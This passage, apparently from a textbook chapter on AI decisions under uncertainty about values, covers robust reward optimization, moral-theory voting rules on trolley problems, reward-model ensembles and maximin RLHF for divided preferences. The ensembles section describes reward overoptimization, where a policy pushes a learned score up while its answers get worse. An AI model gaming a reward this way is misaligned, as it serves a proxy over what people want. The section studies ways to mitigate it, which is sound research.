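The worst cases are a small share of the reward hypotheses, such as the 1% on which the policy does worst. The agent maximizes the ordinary expected return if λ is 1 and considers only the worst cases if λ is 0.

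In one experiment, an agent had to decide whether to replace a factory's machine parts or let the machines age. Replacing parts was expensive, while letting the machines age had a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 possible reward functions and used the worst 1%. The agent with λ = 1 never replaced parts, while the agent with λ = 0 sometimes replaced them in the middle two of the four states and always did in the last, so it hedged partly by randomizing. In a factory with many machines, that amounts to replacing parts in a fraction of them.

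Brown and colleagues report that giving up a little expected return greatly improved the worst cases. But if neglect does little harm, every repair is wasted.

In the linear two-project budget, if the worst cases make up no more than 40% of the total credence, the rule switches abruptly from dividing the budget evenly to giving everything to project A as λ rises above 5/6. Compared with funding only project A, the even split lowers the result from 1 to 0.5 if hypothesis A is right and raises it from 0 to 0.5 if hypothesis B is right.

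In another experiment, an agent saw a demonstration that avoided red cells, then had to find its way from a region the demonstration had not covered. With λ = 0, the most cautious setting, the agent took a shortcut through a red cell because white cells might also carry penalties. When it measured its return relative to the demonstrator's, with λ still at 0, it avoided red cells completely. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to continuous movements and reported large improvements when demonstrations left the reward very uncertain.

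### Moral theories that vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents on versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch the trolley to a track with two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as especially bad.

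| Theory | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Under the first rule, *Nash voting*, an imaginary voter for each theory has the same budget of votes, and the agent multiplies the votes by its credences. Each voter learns to cast all its votes for its favorite action, so the more probable theory wins outright. Apart from minor artifacts of training, the agent never chose the switch. It did so occasionally when the voters had trained without knowing which theory they would face, which made tactical voting harder. Despite its name, Nash voting differs sharply from the Nash bargaining rule. If X is above 2 and the disagreement utilities are set to each theory's worst result, bargaining would never select pushing or doing nothing outright, because each is the worst option on one theory.

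The second rule, *variance voting*, divides each theory's values by their standard deviation, multiplies them by the credence in that theory and adds the results. Agents using it chose the switch whenever the two credences were fairly close. In a simplified calculation with X equal to 10 and the values standardized over these three actions alone, switching is best at any credence in utilitarianism between about 0.23 and 0.88.

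Once the standard deviations are fixed, variance voting is a weighted sum. The agent therefore compromises because of the options available, as Armstrong's robot did when he added new squares to its world, and needs no aversion to risk across hypotheses. Switching is only one unit worse than the best action on either theory, while pushing the man because utilitarianism is slightly more probable is four units worse than the best action if deontology is right.

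When theories are standardized, adding an option that is bad on all of them can change the decision, as it did in the example of Abdullah's migraine research. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, to a simpler problem in which switching the trolley harms one person. Doomsday is never the best action on either theory, but adding it made the standardizing agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. If ten people are on the main track and we standardize over that one decision, the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching rises from 0.50 to 0.77. Adding doomsday did not affect Nash voting.

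### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons to score answers. If training pushes the score too far, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, an example of Goodhart's law. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether using several reward models could prevent this. They trained five on the same data with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean.

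Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 5, while four give another answer 4 and the fifth gives it 12. The second answer has the higher mean, 5.6, but the lowest-score rule picks the first because the second answer's lowest score is 4. The penalty rule, with the setting that worked best for Coste and colleagues when selecting answers, also picks the first, because the models' disagreement reduces the second answer's score to about 0.5.

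A larger reward model stood in for human judgment, so the experimenters could measure true quality. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three methods improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%. With these labels, selecting by the mean began to make the answers worse, but selecting by either of the two cautious rules didn't. When the experimenters trained the model instead of only selecting answers, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

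The cautious rules matched or beat a single reward model at every penalty tested, so caution had no measurable downside here. But this is limited evidence for hedging between *values*. The five models were estimates of the same reward, so if only one of them rates an answer highly, that rating is probably an error. An agent with accurate credences would lower its estimate for that answer even if it were not averse to risk across hypotheses. Using the lowest score also gives no protection if all five models make the same mistake, which is a serious possibility when they learn from the same data.

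More recent proposals develop these rules. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for uncertainty when choosing among answers, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to a method that learns directly from preferences. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a probability distribution over scores instead of one score, and derives a single effective reward from that distribution.

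### Training on divided preferences

Reward models can also disagree because people want different things. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trained a language model to maximize the reward of whichever group it served worst, and compared this with training on a single reward model fitted to everyone's preferences. The table gives win rates in percent for two pairs of groups, as judged by GPT-4. The ratios describe how unevenly the data represented the groups.

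| Training | First pair, A | First pair, B | Second pair, A | Second pair, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 |

Maximin favors the worse-off group, but it barely hurt group A. In both pairs, both groups did better under maximin than with one reward model at a ratio of 10:1. This could not have happened if helping one group had always harmed the other, so some answers must have served both groups fairly well. The comparison doesn't test the weighted sum V, because the single reward model was fitted to mixed comparisons. Learning each group's reward separately and adding them up might have found the same answers as maximin.

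*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that training with the worst-case rule, maximin, served a minority less well as its share of the data shrank. In principle, the rule fully protects a small group, but a reward model trained on only a few of the group's comparisons may misrepresent what its members want.

Other methods reward balance without optimizing only for the worst-off group. *GTAlign* (2025) multiplied a score for the user's welfare by one for the model's, each raised to a power, instead of adding the scores. This produced the highest social welfare of the four reward designs it compared, with an average improvement of 7.2%. *TriAlign* (2026) adds the logarithms of different groups' rewards to the objective, because the average alone may favor majorities. Both methods combine scores with a concave rule, so they can favor balance even if each score is linear in resources.

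*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a practical drawback of such rules. If fairness depends on each group's expected total, no fixed reward for a single step can express it, because one more unit for group A is worth more when A is behind than when it is ahead. A designer who abandons the simple sum therefore loses the step-by-step rewards that make ordinary reinforcement learning convenient.

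### Risk attitudes of language models

Researchers also measure risk attitudes by asking language models to choose between gambles. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two models with survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. They fitted the power family of utility functions to the choices and found both models more risk-averse than the people. OpenAI's o1-mini was closer to the human answers than the other model. The models' predictions for Nanjing and Hong Kong were further from people's answers when the prompts were in Chinese than in English.

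This dependence on language makes it doubtful that the fitted curve describes a stable utility function. The models' task was also to reproduce human choices, so their caution may reflect errors in predicting people more than any values of their own.

Developers can also adjust caution directly. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model whose users can choose how strongly it avoids rare but severe harmful answers. This caution concerns what the model might produce rather than which account of value is right. To test for caution about value, one could give a model even credences in two moral theories and offer it Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's acts a and b, which have the same expected value across hypotheses. A model that reliably chose act a, even when act b came with a small bonus on both theories, would be averse to risk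 across hypotheses.
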